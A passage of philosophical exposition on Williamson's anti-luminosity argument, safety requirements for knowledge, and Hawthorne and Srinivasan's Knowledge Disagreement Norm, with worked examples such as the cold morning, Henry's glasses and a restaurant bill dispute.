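Jonathan Vogel, whose objection Srinivasan reports, wants a weaker requirement, that beliefs in similar cases not be false rather than that they be true. The two requirements differ only if some claims are neither true nor false, as some philosophers think happens in borderline cases. Suppose that between feeling cold and not feeling cold there is a period when it is neither true nor false that the woman feels cold. At the last moment when it is true that she feels cold, she might know it on Vogel's requirement even if she would go on believing it into that period, because her belief would not be false there.

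Vogel imagines a baseball umpire who is right about every clear pitch but occasionally calls a "ball" on a pitch too close to call even on television replay. Vogel thinks the umpire knows what happened on all the clear pitches. Srinivasan disagrees. The umpire sometimes believes a pitch is a ball when it isn't, and she thinks these nearby mistakes prevent him from knowing in some of the clear cases.

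She also cites one of Vogel's own examples. An urn contains some perfectly red chips and some borderline red ones. Before someone draws a chip at random, you believe that it will be red, and it turns out to be perfectly red. Vogel agrees that you did not know this, even though a borderline chip would have made your belief neither true nor false, rather than false. He could answer that you were guessing, whereas the umpire was watching the ball.

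Another of Srinivasan's cases avoids this difference. You point at a tollbooth and say "That's a tollbooth", but you have taken a drug that could easily have made you hallucinate one. If it had, "that" would have referred to nothing, and on her view your belief would have been neither true nor false. It still seems that you do not know you are pointing at a tollbooth. This makes Vogel's requirement harder to accept in general. His objection also doesn't apply if, as Williamson thinks, even vague words have sharp boundaries.

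Some philosophers reject the safety requirement altogether, including Anthony Brueckner and Oreste Fiocco, Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, Juan Comesaña, and Earl Conee. They describe pairs of cases in which a person supposedly knows something in one case and falsely believes it in another, very similar case. Berker finds none of these examples convincing, although any that worked would help him oppose Williamson's conclusion. In each pair, he says, it is unclear either that the person has knowledge in the first case or that the second case is similar enough. Srinivasan addresses her defence to people who already accept safety in some form, and she does not answer these philosophers.

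### When the feeling and the belief cannot come apart

BEL\* requires that the woman could easily have believed that she felt cold when she did not. Many luminists deny that this is possible because they think feeling cold has a **constitutive connection** with believing that one feels cold, meaning that the connection is part of what it is to feel cold. Srinivasan adapts a version of this view from Berker, **CON**: once the woman has considered the question as fully as she can, she believes that she feels cold exactly when she does.

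Weatherson illustrates how this could be true by imagining a Mr Davis, whose brain is wired so that a single brain state is both his feeling cold and his belief that he feels cold. The belief ends when the feeling does, so it can never be false. Mr Davis can also form a separate judgment about his feelings by a sort of inner observation. Weatherson allows that this judgment may be unsafe near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold, but Mr Davis would still be in a position to know how he feels, because he has the other belief. Other luminists suggest that whether a person feels cold depends partly on how she would judge the matter if she attended to it.

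If CON is true, BEL\* is false. Applied to the last moment at which the woman feels cold, BEL\* requires a possible case in which she has the sensations of the next millisecond, and so does not feel cold, but believes that she does. CON rules out such a case as long as she is attending.

To show why the connection matters, Berker compares feeling cold with the temperature outside. Someone might judge from how the air feels that it is colder than a certain temperature, and by luck stop believing this exactly when it stops being true. A luminist can say that no luck is involved when the same thing happens with feeling cold. If people learned about their sensations through a kind of inner eye, we should expect that eye to be inexact, as ordinary eyes are, but most luminists reject this picture.

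Berker argues that experience and belief must have some connection, though he does not try to prove CON. Ernest Sosa once described a man in whom evil demons have made experiences wildly inconsistent with beliefs. For example, he believes he has a splitting headache when his head does not hurt at all. Berker thinks no such man is possible. This claim is much weaker than CON, as he acknowledges, because ruling out complete disorder does not rule out an error of one millisecond.

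### Confidence-safety

Williamson anticipated this objection, and his official argument for MAR uses degrees of confidence. By confidence he means how much a person relies on a claim, and enough of it amounts to belief. Srinivasan states the requirement, **confidence-safety**, as follows: if a person knows with a certain degree of confidence that a condition obtains, it also obtains in every sufficiently similar case in which her confidence is at most slightly lower.

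A premise like BEL\* provides the link to the next moment. If the woman at one moment has a certain degree of confidence that she feels cold, there is a similar possible case in which she has the sensations of the next millisecond and at most slightly less confidence. The same point about dispositions supports this premise, since people tend to have similar confidence in similar situations. MAR then follows by the same steps as before, with confidence-safety in place of belief-safety.

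This argument does not conflict with CON. Suppose the woman believes a claim when her confidence in it is at least 80 percent. At 8:30 she feels cold and is exactly 80 percent confident that she does. One millisecond later she no longer feels cold, and her confidence has fallen to just under 80 percent. She has stopped believing that she feels cold at the right moment, as CON requires, but she is still almost as confident of it as before, although it is now false. By confidence-safety, she did not know at 8:30 that she felt cold.

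Many luminists reply that knowledge does not require confidence-safety. Cohen points out that at 8:30 the woman only just feels cold and only just believes that she does, and he asks how her confidence is misplaced. Berker develops the point with an imaginary unit for how cold someone feels, the "freezon". A person goes steadily from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls with it from 100 percent to 0. She counts as feeling cold when she is above 30 freezons, and as believing that she feels cold when her confidence is above 80 percent, so the feeling and the belief end at the same moment. Berker says that her beliefs are as reliable as they could be, and that it would be absurd to say that she ever feels cold without knowing it.

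Srinivasan answers with the case of Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the proportion that is full, and he believes this exactly when it is true. But when the glass is only a fifth full, he is still 20 percent confident that it is at least half full, though it obviously is not. When it is four-fifths full, he is only 80 percent confident. Henry is a poor judge of glasses, although all his beliefs about them are true. Berker's original subject has the same fault. At 0 freezons she is well below the threshold for feeling cold, but she is still 50 percent confident that she feels cold.

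Berker has a better example, which this reply does not address. A person could be almost certain that she feels cold until just before the feeling ends, and then lose confidence very quickly but continuously. Her confidence would still pass through values just above and just below the threshold for belief, so if we compare moments that are close enough together, confidence-safety implies that her last belief is not knowledge. Berker thinks this standard is far too high. No physical warning light could change colour at the exact instant a room passed a certain temperature, but we would still call a good one reliable.

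Srinivasan has her own version of this example. Henrietta watches glasses drain, and has almost no confidence that a glass is at least half empty until it nearly is. Her confidence then rises sharply, reaching 80 percent, her threshold for belief, exactly when the glass is half empty. Srinivasan still doubts that Henrietta then knows that the glass is at least half empty. Just before, Henrietta was 79 percent confident of the same claim when it was false. If she had several independent decisions that depended on the claim, we could expect her to act on it in some of them.

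Srinivasan also imagines Mirra, who sees a row of real barns with a row of fake barns behind it. Mirra believes with 70 percent confidence that the first row consists of barns, and is 69 percent confident that the second row does. Because her threshold for belief is 70 percent, she reliably avoids forming a false belief. Srinivasan finds it odd to say that Mirra knows the first row is real. It is odd, but the fake barns may not be the reason, since many people would hesitate to credit anyone with knowledge of something she was only 70 percent confident about, even with no fake barns nearby.

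Berker warns that requiring perfect reliability leads to scepticism. Srinivasan replies that imperfect judges can still know a great deal under confidence-safety, since even Henry sometimes knows that a glass is at least half full. She is right that the requirement is compatible with most ordinary knowledge. But the dispute is about the boundary, where confidence-safety requires a discontinuous change in confidence from anyone who is to know in every case. Whether knowledge requires this is the hardest question in the debate, and the examples of Henrietta and the warning light do not settle it.

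### An assumption about creatures like us

Both parts of Srinivasan's defence combine a safety requirement with the empirical assumption that people who believe something, or have some confidence in it, tend towards similar attitudes in very similar situations. The assumption replaces Williamson's appeal to limited powers of discrimination, which a luminist might say begs the question. It also avoids confusing the ability to tell two sensations apart with the ability to classify each as cold or not cold. The first would not guarantee the second, just as a person may be able to hear that French and German sound different without knowing which of them she is hearing.

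The assumption could be false of some creatures. If Henrietta's confidence jumped straight from 0 to 80 percent when the glass became half empty, it would be luminous to her that the glass was at least half empty. Srinivasan accepts this, but thinks that luminists who describe possible creatures with perfect self-access have changed the subject, because the important question is whether *we* are like that. Berker anticipated this reply and objected that it requires showing that human confidence always behaves in the wrong way near the boundary, which a constitutive connection might prevent.

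Srinivasan relies on what we know about ourselves rather than on measurements. She also relies on the fact, which Berker accepts, that physical systems rarely jump between states without passing through intermediate ones. DOXDIS requires only *some* disposition to repeat a belief, and it would be surprising if people lacked even that. But DOXDIS is still an assumption about a particular kind of believer, and it would need separate support for other kinds, such as language models.

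Luminists can also treat self-knowledge as a special case. On one view, it is a conceptual truth that people can know their own sensations, and knowing them is not an achievement that could be more or less reliable, so no safety requirement applies. Srinivasan replies that luminists who take this view have conceded much of Williamson's point, because the "knowledge" they defend is no longer an instance of knowledge in general. She adds that philosophers often adopt constitutive accounts like this one to save luminosity, so the accounts give it little independent support.

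### Does the argument reach belief?

Disagreement norms tell people to keep or revise their beliefs, so it matters whether people can always know what they believe. Srinivasan's defence focuses on sensations, and De Rizzo notes that it may not extend to every mental state. He assumes for the sake of argument that it does, but tries to show that belief can still be luminous.

He starts with a separate argument of Williamson's against the KK principle. The short-sighted Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. Magoo knows that it is not 1 inch tall. He also knows that, because his eyesight is inexact, he would not know this if the tree were 2 inches tall. By KK, he knows that he knows the tree is not 1 inch tall, so he can infer that it is not 2 inches tall. After 665 rounds of this reasoning, he would know that the tree is not 666 inches tall, which is impossible because that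 is its height.

De Rizzo shows that the argument loses its force if we replace knowledge with belief throughout. Mr Magoo ends up believing that the tree is not 666 inches tall, but this belief can simply be false. Suppose instead that we keep his knowledge of his eyesight and assume only that he always knows what he believes. He then knows that he *believes* the tree is not 1 inch tall, but he would need to know that he *knows* it to rule out 2 inches, so he cannot make even the argument's first inference from this assumption.

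The Cold Morning argument is a more serious threat. At dawn the woman believes she feels cold, and at noon she does not believe it. To show that belief is not luminous, the argument requires a new version of MAR: if she knows at one moment that she believes she feels cold, she still believes it one millisecond later. This would follow, by Srinivasan's method, from confidence-safety and a premise about how confident the woman is *that she has the belief*.

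De Rizzo replies that a person's confidence about her own beliefs may be tied to her confidence about the world. He draws on several accounts of how people know what they believe. Gareth Evans held that a person finds out whether she believes that it will rain by considering whether it will rain, not by inspecting her mind. Sydney Shoemaker held that a belief and the belief that one has it partly share their physical basis. De Rizzo extends the idea to degrees of confidence in two ways:

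- **HCON:** There is some level of confidence in a claim at or above which a person is completely confident that she believes the claim, and below which she has no confidence that she believes it.
- **HCON\*:** A person's confidence that she believes a claim always equals her confidence in the claim.

Under HCON, people's confidence makes the kind of jump that would have made Henrietta's knowledge safe. When the woman stops believing that she feels cold, her confidence that she has this belief falls from 100 percent to 0, so there is no similar case in which it is only slightly lower. De Rizzo compares this with recognising a man walking towards you. You look for some time without believing he is anyone in particular, and then you suddenly realise who he is.

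He allows that the fall may be very steep rather than a strict jump, as long as no case lies in between. But Berker's point about short intervals counts against him. If the fall is continuous, we can choose moments so close together that her confidence differs only slightly between them, and confidence-safety applies again. HCON therefore has to describe a true discontinuity, and it is not clear why these should be more common in people's beliefs about their beliefs than elsewhere in nature.

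HCON\* allows a gradual fall, so De Rizzo has to argue that confidence-safety does not apply. He imagines a thermometer in a slowly warming liquid and a second device that always displays the thermometer's current reading. The fact that the thermometer later rises above 20 degrees does not show that the device was unreliable when it displayed 20. He thinks that if people track their own beliefs in this way, there is no reason to demand a margin for error.

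The comparison does not fit HCON\* very well, and De Rizzo notes that the example can be read as supporting either principle. The device switches cleanly from one reading to the next, whereas a person who satisfies HCON\* is more like Henry. If she is 40 percent confident that it will rain, she does not believe that it will, but she is 40 percent confident that she believes it. If she is 90 percent confident of rain and clearly believes it, she is still only 90 percent confident that she believes it. This does not look like the perfect tracking that would make a safety requirement unnecessary.

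De Rizzo also appeals to psychological research on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. In visual experiments, people classify a stimulus and then rate how likely they are to be right, and their confidence tends to track their success. He regards this as indirect and inconclusive support, which depends on treating a rating of one's answer as an attitude towards one's belief. That assumption is questionable, because someone can be quite sure that she believes the stimulus was tilted to the left but much less sure that her belief is correct. The ratings seem to measure the second kind of confidence, while HCON and HCON\* are about the first.

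De Rizzo has shown that a luminist about belief has a possible way to resist the anti-luminosity argument, but not that people satisfy either principle. He claims only to have removed a major obstacle to the luminosity of belief.

### Which premises remain contested

Confidence-safety is the most doubtful premise, but the argument needs it only for conditions that might not be separate from the belief that they obtain. For other conditions, belief-safety and BEL\* are enough. Weatherson rejects the argument for feeling cold but accepts it for these other conditions, such as knowing where to buy the best Guinness. That knowledge is clearly a different state from believing that one has it, so a person can have it without knowing that she does. Anyone who accepts safety and BEL\* therefore has a much more secure case against KK than against the luminosity of sensations.

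Rationality is harder to classify. Berker points out that an internalist may think that if a person has reflected as fully as she can and believes that one of her beliefs is rational, then it is rational. That would be another constitutive connection, and Williamson would have to argue against it separately or rely on confidence-safety. The dispute therefore matters more for norms stated in terms of rational belief than for norms stated in terms of knowledge.

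Berker also notes that even a successful argument would only limit what people can *know* about their condition. Justified beliefs can be false, so they cannot be subject to a safety requirement of this kind. A person may justifiably believe that a book is on her desk when a burglar has just taken it. The Cold Morning argument therefore leaves open that someone who feels cold is always in a position to believe justifiably that she does. Perhaps someone following a norm could likewise always have a justified belief about what it requires. Williamson's dial example gives some reason to doubt this, since the woman's evidence can strongly support the conclusion that a rational belief is irrational.

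## Why no disagreement norm is transparent: Hawthorne and Srinivasan's case

In *Disagreement Without Transparency*, Hawthorne and Srinivasan call it a vain hope to expect a principled, general and intuitively satisfying answer to the question of how to respond to disagreement. They argue that there is no such answer because no condition is transparent. They still propose a rule, although people who follow it often cannot tell what it requires.

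### The Knowledge Disagreement Norm

The Knowledge Disagreement Norm (KDN) applies when one person believes a claim and another believes that it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its three clauses, which in plainer words are:

- **Trust:** She ought to trust the other person and change sides if and only if trusting him would result in her knowing that the claim is false.
- **Dismiss:** She ought to dismiss him and keep her belief if and only if sticking to it would result in her knowing that the claim is true.
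- **Suspend:** In all other cases, she ought to suspend judgment.

These clauses follow from a ranking of outcomes. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion (2021), in *Disagreement and epistemic improvement*, quote Hawthorne and Srinivasan's remark that if knowledge is the central goal of inquiry, it is natural to rank knowledge first, withholding belief second, and belief without knowledge last. The person can trust, stick or suspend. Trusting and sticking cannot both give her knowledge, because the claim is not both true and false. If one of them would give her knowledge, that option is best. If neither would, suspending judgment is better, because trusting and sticking would both leave her with belief without knowledge.

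For example, two passengers on a platform disagree about whether the next train stops at Oxford. The woman read the current timetable this morning and says it does, while the man remembers last year's and says it doesn't. If she knows this and would still know it if she kept her belief, she should keep it. He should trust her if doing so would give him knowledge too. If both are relying on last year's timetable, neither keeping their own belief nor trusting the other would give them knowledge, so both should suspend judgment, even though one of them must be right.

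KDN therefore gives the same verdict as conciliationism in some disputes and as steadfastness in others. According to the encyclopedia, one merit of KDN is that if everyone followed it, the parties to a dispute would tend to have as much knowledge as possible between them. KDN also gives the verdicts that seemed right for the two language models that date the Suez Canal to 1869, if the dependable model can be said to know the date and the lucky one cannot.

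### Experts, novices and degrees of confidence

None of KDN's clauses refers to epistemic peers. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion regard this as an advantage because disagreements between people with roughly the same evidence and abilities are idealised or at best rare. A patient who thinks antibiotics will cure her cold can come to know that they won't by trusting her pharmacist, so KDN requires her to trust him. The pharmacist already knows, so he should dismiss her opinion. We can apply KDN here without first working out how far apart they are in expertise.

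The norm can also favour the less qualified person. Suppose a trainee nurse has correctly read on a chart that a patient's dose is 5 milligrams, and a senior doctor with an excellent record insists from memory that it is 50. If the nurse would still know the dose after hearing him, KDN requires her to keep her belief. The doctor's seniority matters under KDN only if it affects who would know the dose. In the *Introduction* to the volume containing the chapter, Christensen and Lackey (2013) say that Hawthorne and Srinivasan raise difficulties for the view that a person who knows something should stop believing it when someone disagrees, even an apparent superior.

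KDN is about outright belief, so it does not determine what to do when one person is 0.7 confident in a claim and another is 0.3 confident. Following Williamson, Faria (2022) suggests in *Gnostic Disagreement Norms* that norms of this kind can be extended by treating confidence as belief about probability. For example, we can treat being 0.9 confident that a lottery ticket will lose as believing that the probability of its losing is 0.9. A person can know this probability without knowing that the ticket will lose. Under this extension of KDN, someone who is 0.7 confident should keep that confidence if she would know that the probability is 0.7. This makes the norm more general but harder to follow, because she may be unable to tell a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.69.

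### Is suspending judgment better than being right by luck?

Broncano-Berrocal and Simion object to the ranking behind KDN. They agree that knowledge is the best outcome if knowledge is the goal, but they deny that withholding belief must come second, and suggest that true belief ranks at least that high. Suppose the woman on the platform has a true belief with quite good support, just not enough for knowledge. KDN requires her to give it up, although she seems closer to knowledge with the belief than without it. The man has a false belief with poor support and could exchange it for a true one with better support, but KDN requires him to suspend judgment instead.

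A defender of KDN might answer that people should believe only what they know, and that suspending judgment does not break this rule. But the defender then has to show that obeying the rule is worth more than having a true belief. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion also consider an appeal to obligations that arise only after someone has done wrong, like the obligation to apologise. Such an obligation might require anyone who fails to comply with KDN to at least believe the truth. This does not help, because KDN itself sometimes requires suspending judgment, so suspending judgment would still rank above a true belief that is not knowledge.

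This is a strong objection to the third clause, but changing the ranking would not make the norm transparent. A norm that valued true belief above suspension would depend on which person was right, which is what they disagree about.

### The objection that nobody can tell

A more obvious objection is that people cannot follow KDN because they often don't know which clause applies to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this problem is especially pressing in a disagreement, because at least one of the two people does not know what he thinks he knows, and it may be unclear to both which one.

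Broncano-Berrocal and Simion add that if I knew that you were the one with knowledge, I would stop disagreeing with you. We can turn this remark into an argument about the first clause. Suppose the man on the platform knows that trusting the woman would give him knowledge that the train stops at Oxford. Nobody can know a falsehood, and his trusting her has no effect on where the train stops, so he can infer that it stops there. To discover that the first clause applies, he must therefore already be in a position to know that he is wrong. Similarly, to discover that the second clause applies, the woman must already be in a position to know that she is right. So KDN cannot settle the dispute for someone who had no way of settling it before.

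Hawthorne and Srinivasan reply that rival norms are not transparent either. As Broncano-Berrocal and Simion report the argument, people have imperfect access to their own minds as well as to the outside world, so even a norm that depended only on a person's own mind would not be transparent. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion accept this defence. The encyclopedia adds that the objection assumes norms must be perfectly operationalizable, meaning that their followers are always in a position to know whether they are complying. Whether norms must meet this standard is a separate question.

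The reply is partly right. If every norm fails a test, the fact that one norm fails it is no reason to prefer another. But norms can fail the test to very different degrees. The anti-luminosity argument guarantees failures only in borderline cases, and the man on the platform is not in one. He is relying on an old timetable and has no idea that anything is wrong. A critic of KDN could accept that followers of any norm sometimes can't tell whether they are complying with it, and still object that with KDN this happens in ordinary disputes, not just borderline cases.

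### From conditions to norms

Hawthorne and Srinivasan's conclusion requires a step from the conditions that norms mention to the norms themselves. Take any norm that requires an action A if a condition C obtains, and does not require A otherwise. Suppose that C is not luminous, so there is a case in which C obtains but the norm's follower is not in a position to know that it does. We can show that in this case she is not in a position to know that she ought to do A:

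1. C obtains, so the norm requires her to do A.
2. Suppose she is in a position to know that the norm requires her to do A.
3. She knows what the norm is, so she knows that it requires A only if C obtains.
4. She can then infer, without any new evidence, that C obtains.
5. But she is not in a position to know that C obtains, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

If C is luminous but not transparent, there is a case in which C does not obtain and she is not in a position to know that it does not. By the same reasoning, she is then not in a position to know that the norm does not require A. A norm of this form is therefore operationalizable only if its condition is transparent.

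The argument assumes that she knows the norm and can make an easy inference. Someone who did not know the norm, or who reasoned badly, would have even more trouble working out what it required. Outside advice does not affect the argument. If a reliable adviser told her to do A, she could infer that C obtained, but the adviser's word would be new evidence.

*Disagreement Without Transparency* claims in its abstract that no condition is transparent. This is stronger than Williamson's conclusion, which allows a few exceptions, but those exceptions are of little use for disagreement norms. A norm whose condition always obtains gives the same instruction in every dispute, for example that people should never change their minds. Even "suspend judgment whenever someone disagrees" has a condition that is not transparent, because a friend can move gradually from mild doubt to flat denial, and at some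 moments it will be unclear whether she disagrees yet.

Someone following a norm may also have trouble knowing whether she has complied with it. If the norm requires her to keep a belief, and the belief slowly fades, she may not be in a position to know that she still has it. De Rizzo's defence of the luminosity of belief would remove this difficulty if it succeeded, but it would not make C transparent.

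### Retreating to how things seem

A natural response is to weaken the condition so that the norm requires people to keep a belief if they *seem* to themselves to know it is true, even if they don't know it. The man with the old timetable could then follow the norm, because he seems to himself to know where the train stops.

But seeming to know is a condition that people can gradually enter or leave. If the man starts to wonder how old his timetable is, his confidence that he knows may fade over several minutes. At some moment it will still seem to him that he knows, but if Williamson is right about appearances, he will not be in a position to know that it seems so. The argument of the previous section then applies with "seems to know" as condition C. Moving to what *seems to seem* to him creates another condition of the same kind.

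Each retreat makes the norm easier to follow, but the norm also loses its connection with being right. If the man may keep his belief because he seems to know, so may anyone whose overconfidence makes a bad guess feel like knowledge.

Conciliationists face a version of this choice. Christensen and Lackey say that how much a person should revise her belief depends on what she believes about the other person's credentials or, "perhaps better", on what she has good reason to believe about them. The second formulation allows for someone who is careful but misinformed about her friend's abilities. But a person can gain or lose good reason to trust a friend gradually, just as the passenger in the empty station gradually lost her reason to expect a train.

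Another possible fallback is a norm based on probability. Faria considers one, adapted from Littlejohn and Dutant's account of rational belief, on which a person should hold steadfast if and only if it is probable that she knows. We can test this norm on Williamson's dial with 60 positions, where the woman can rule out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. Suppose "probable" means more likely than not, and she believes that the hand is between 3:36 and 4:24. She knows this if and only if the hand is at 3:48, 4:00 or 4:12.

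- If the hand is at 4:12, her evidence leaves 4:00, 4:12 and 4:24 open. She would know the claim at two of these three positions, so the probability that she knows it is 2/3, and she should hold steadfast.
- If the hand is at 4:24, her evidence leaves 4:12, 4:24 and 4:36 open. She would know the claim at only one of them, so the probability that she knows it is 1/3, and she should not hold steadfast.

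When the hand is at 4:12, she cannot rule out that it is at 4:24. So although she should hold steadfast, she is not in a position to know that she should. If someone denies her claim and gives her no new evidence, the norm requires her to keep her belief, but she cannot tell that it does.

A more radical retreat would make what a person ought to do depend on what she believes she ought to do. In her thesis, Srinivasan suggests that a constitutive connection of this kind is the best hope for philosophers who want to avoid her conclusion. But then there would be no independent fact about what a person ought to do that she could get wrong. On the simplest version of this view, someone who is sure that she should ignore all her critics would be right. Few people who disagree about how to respond to disagreement would accept this answer.

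### Two diners and four norms

Christensen's restaurant case, with some details added here, shows what different norms require people to detect. Five people share a bill that comes to $215 with the tip. Ana and Ben, who are equally good at arithmetic, each work out one person's share in their heads. Ana gets the correct answer, $43. Ben mistakenly adds the bill up to $225 and gets $45. Each then hears the other's answer.

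| Norm | What Ana should do | What Ben should do | What they must detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Weight View | Treat $43 and $45 as equally likely | The same | How reliable the other is, judged without the disputed sums |
| Right-reasons view | Keep $43 | Change to $43 | Which figure the original evidence supports |
| Lackey's justificationist norm | Lose confidence in $43 | Lose confidence in $45 | How well justified their confidence was, and whether their own condition favours them |
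| KDN | Keep $43 if she would still know it, and otherwise suspend judgment | Accept $43 if trusting Ana would give him knowledge, and otherwise suspend judgment | Which response would yield knowledge |

To show that the **Equal Weight View** is not transparent, suppose Ben drinks wine slowly through an evening while Ana keeps asking herself whether he is still her peer, meaning about as reliable as she is. He is at first, but by midnight he obviously isn't. At some point he is still her peer, but one more sip would make him slightly too unreliable. If she believes at that point that he is her peer, she would also be somewhat disposed to believe it after the next sip, when it would be false. By the safety requirement, she therefore doesn't know at that point that he is her peer, although he is.

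A conciliationist could avoid a sharp boundary between peers and non-peers by letting the required confidence change gradually with Ben's reliability. Ana would then rarely know exactly how confident to be, but it might seem that a small mistake about Ben would have only a small effect. This is not always so. Assume that each diner's chance of making a mistake is independent of the other's, and ignore the possibility that both are wrong. Let *a* be Ana's chance of getting such sums right and *b* be Ben's. Once they disagree, the probability that Ana is the one who is right is:

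*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*]

If Ana and Ben are each right 95 percent of the time, the probability that Ana is right when they disagree is 50 percent. If Ben is right 94 percent of the time, it rises to about 55 percent, and if he is right 90 percent of the time, to about 68 percent. When both are very reliable, Ana has to detect small differences in their reliability to know how confident she should be.

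To apply the argument to the **right-reasons view**, we need a case in which Ana's evidence changes gradually, because the figures on the bill support $43 for as long as she can see them. Suppose the waiter takes the bill away, and her memory of the figures fades while she argues with Ben on the way home. At first, what she remembers supports $43, but eventually it supports no particular answer. In between, there is a moment when her evidence still supports $43 but she is not in a position to know that it does.

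For **Lackey's norm**, Ana might check her sum again and again before she and Ben compare answers, first in her head, then on paper, then on her phone. After a single quick calculation, her justified confidence is only moderately high, so she should yield to Ben. After enough checks, her confidence is so well justified that she can conclude Ben has made a mistake. Each check makes only a small difference, so when her confidence first becomes well enough justified, she is not in a position to know that it has. She would have been almost as disposed to think it was well enough justified just before, when it wasn't. If Williamson is right, nothing could fully answer Besong's complaint that Lackey offers no way to tell very high justified confidence from moderately high.

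For **KDN**, suppose that Ana and Ben have this argument every night, and that each night she has slept one minute less. She always gives the correct answer. At first she knows it, but after months of lost sleep she is so tired that she is right only by luck. This leaves aside for now whether Ben's opinion affects what she knows. On the last night when sticking to her answer would give her knowledge, KDN requires her to stick to it. But if she believes that night that sticking would give her knowledge, she would be almost as disposed to believe it the next night, when that belief would be false. So she is not in a position to know that she ought to stick to her answer.

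The argument is more secure for some of the four norms than for others. For peerhood and knowledge, belief-safety and Srinivasan's assumption about dispositions are enough. If justification is constitutively connected to beliefs about it, as some internalists think, the series for Lackey's norm needs the more contested requirement of confidence-safety. Hawthorne and Srinivasan's claim that KDN's rivals share its fault is therefore easiest to defend for the Equal Weight View and hardest for strongly internalist norms.

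Some of the norms also fail to be transparent more often than others. On an ordinary evening, before anyone has had much to drink, Ana and Ben may both know that they are about equally reliable, and so know roughly what the Equal Weight View requires of them. The right-reasons view is much harder for Ben to follow. It requires him to change his answer to $43, but his addition seems to show that the evidence supports $45. Unless he adds up the bill again and finds his mistake, he will think that the norm allows him to keep his answer. He can easily misjudge what KDN requires in the same way. Being easier to follow is an advantage of conciliationism, even though it does not make the Equal Weight View transparent.

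### Whether disagreement destroys knowledge

How KDN applies to the diners depends on whether Ana still knows the answer after she hears Ben's. Many philosophers think that learning of an equally reliable person's disagreement can "defeat" knowledge, so that Ana may no longer know the answer even if her belief is still true.

If Ben's answer defeats Ana's knowledge, keeping her answer would not give her knowledge, and neither would trusting Ben, because his answer is false. She falls under the third clause and should suspend judgment. If her disagreement with Ben also prevents him from gaining knowledge by trusting her, he should suspend judgment too, and KDN gives nearly the same verdict as conciliationism. If there is no defeat, KDN gives the right-reasons verdict that Ana should keep her answer and Ben should accept it, provided that he would gain knowledge by trusting her.

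The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if disagreement with a peer can defeat knowledge, KDN can treat such cases under its third clause. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion describe Hawthorne and Srinivasan as rejecting the idea that disagreement can defeat knowledge in this way. The two accounts are compatible because KDN makes the right response depend on who would have knowledge but does not determine when people lose it, so a person can accept the norm on either view of defeat.

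Broncano-Berrocal and Simion point out that if ordinary testimony from a credible person usually defeats knowledge, KDN will require people to suspend judgment in the vast majority of disputes, which sounds extreme. If people usually keep their knowledge, KDN permits what looks like dogmatism. The nurse who has read the chart correctly may dismiss the senior doctor's opinion entirely, as long as she still knows the dose. KDN alone does not settle which of these results to accept, so conciliationists and their opponents are left disagreeing about when people lose knowledge.

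### Praise and blame

According to Broncano-Berrocal and Simion, philosophers who reject defeat explain away the appearance of dogmatism by distinguishing what a person ought to believe from whether she deserves blame. The nurse believes what she ought to believe, because she knows it. But if she ignores a credible warning, she is blameworthy for how she treats evidence. People notice that she deserves blame and mistakenly conclude that her belief is impermissible. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion are sceptical of this explanation but accept it for the sake of argument. It does seem odd to blame someone for ignoring a warning that shouldn't have changed her belief. A defender could reply that the habit of ignoring warnings is bad even when it does no harm on a particular occasion.

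Conversely, Ben may deserve no blame for breaking KDN by keeping his answer if he added the figures carefully and nothing suggested that he had made a mistake.

Srinivasan's thesis generalises this point. Many philosophers have wanted norms that depend only on a person's own mental states, hoping that nobody could break such a norm blamelessly. If people could always tell what mental state they were in, anyone who broke the norm could have known better. Srinivasan argues that if no condition is transparent, people can break any norm unknowingly, and so blamelessly, including norms about their own minds. Her target is the kind of internalism that requires people to have access to whatever justifies their beliefs, rather than the view that justification depends only on mental states.

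Someone who violates a norm unknowingly is not always blameless, because people are often to blame for their ignorance. A driver who never looks at his speedometer has no excuse for not knowing he was speeding. But the anti-luminosity argument concerns people who are attending as closely as they can. If Ana is in a borderline case and cannot find out more by reflection, her ignorance is not due to negligence.

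Srinivasan calls this **normative luck**, meaning that people can fail to do what they ought to do through ignorance that is not their fault. She compares it with the story of Oedipus, who kills his father and marries his mother without being in a position to know who they are. Following the classicist E. R. Dodds, she reads the story as tragic because bad luck, not a flaw in his character, causes Oedipus's downfall. A less dramatic example is a diner who calculates a share of the bill carefully but gets it wrong. Srinivasan thinks philosophers should accept that doing well is not always the same as doing one's best, and that what matters most is sometimes whether a person has done well.

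### What exactly is a vain hope

A correct norm for disagreement may still not satisfy people if its condition is not transparent. They want the norm both to identify the right response and to separate those who deserve blame from those who do not. These aims will then sometimes conflict, because a careful person may break the norm and a careless one may comply with it by luck.

Hawthorne and Srinivasan call this a vain hope. They do not deny that there is a correct norm for disagreement, and they propose one themselves, KDN. A norm can also be useful without being transparent. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion give the example of a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour. A driver with a broken speedometer is not always in a position to know whether she is obeying the limit, but it still applies to her and still makes the roads safer.

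The argument does not show that KDN is correct either. If every norm has the same fault, philosophers have to choose between them on other grounds, and they still disagree about which is best. Justin (2025) defends conciliationism in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, even though other philosophers have written its "obituary". A conciliationist can accept everything Hawthorne and Srinivasan say about transparency and still believe that Ana should lose confidence when she hears Ben's answer.

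Separate rules for arithmetic, medicine and politics would not avoid the problem, because the series about Ana and Ben involve only arithmetic and cause as much trouble for a rule about sums as for a rule about everything. Hawthorne and Srinivasan think that non-transparency threatens the hope for fully satisfying epistemic norms in general, not only norms about disagreement. Even a simple rule like "believe what your evidence supports" has a condition that people can gradually stop meeting, whether or not anyone disagrees with them.

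## Whether a norm must be usable by the person it binds

A norm can be correct even if the people it applies to sometimes cannot tell what it requires. Many philosophers find this hard to accept because they expect a norm to be useful to the person it binds. They therefore make two demands of norms.

According to the **guidance demand**, a norm should always be able to guide the people it applies to. "Believe the truth" fails this demand because it doesn't help someone who does not know what the truth is. Frank Jackson raises this objection to the rule that people should do whatever has the best results. He thinks a guide to action must be present to the agent's mind, so it has to be "a story from the inside of an agent".

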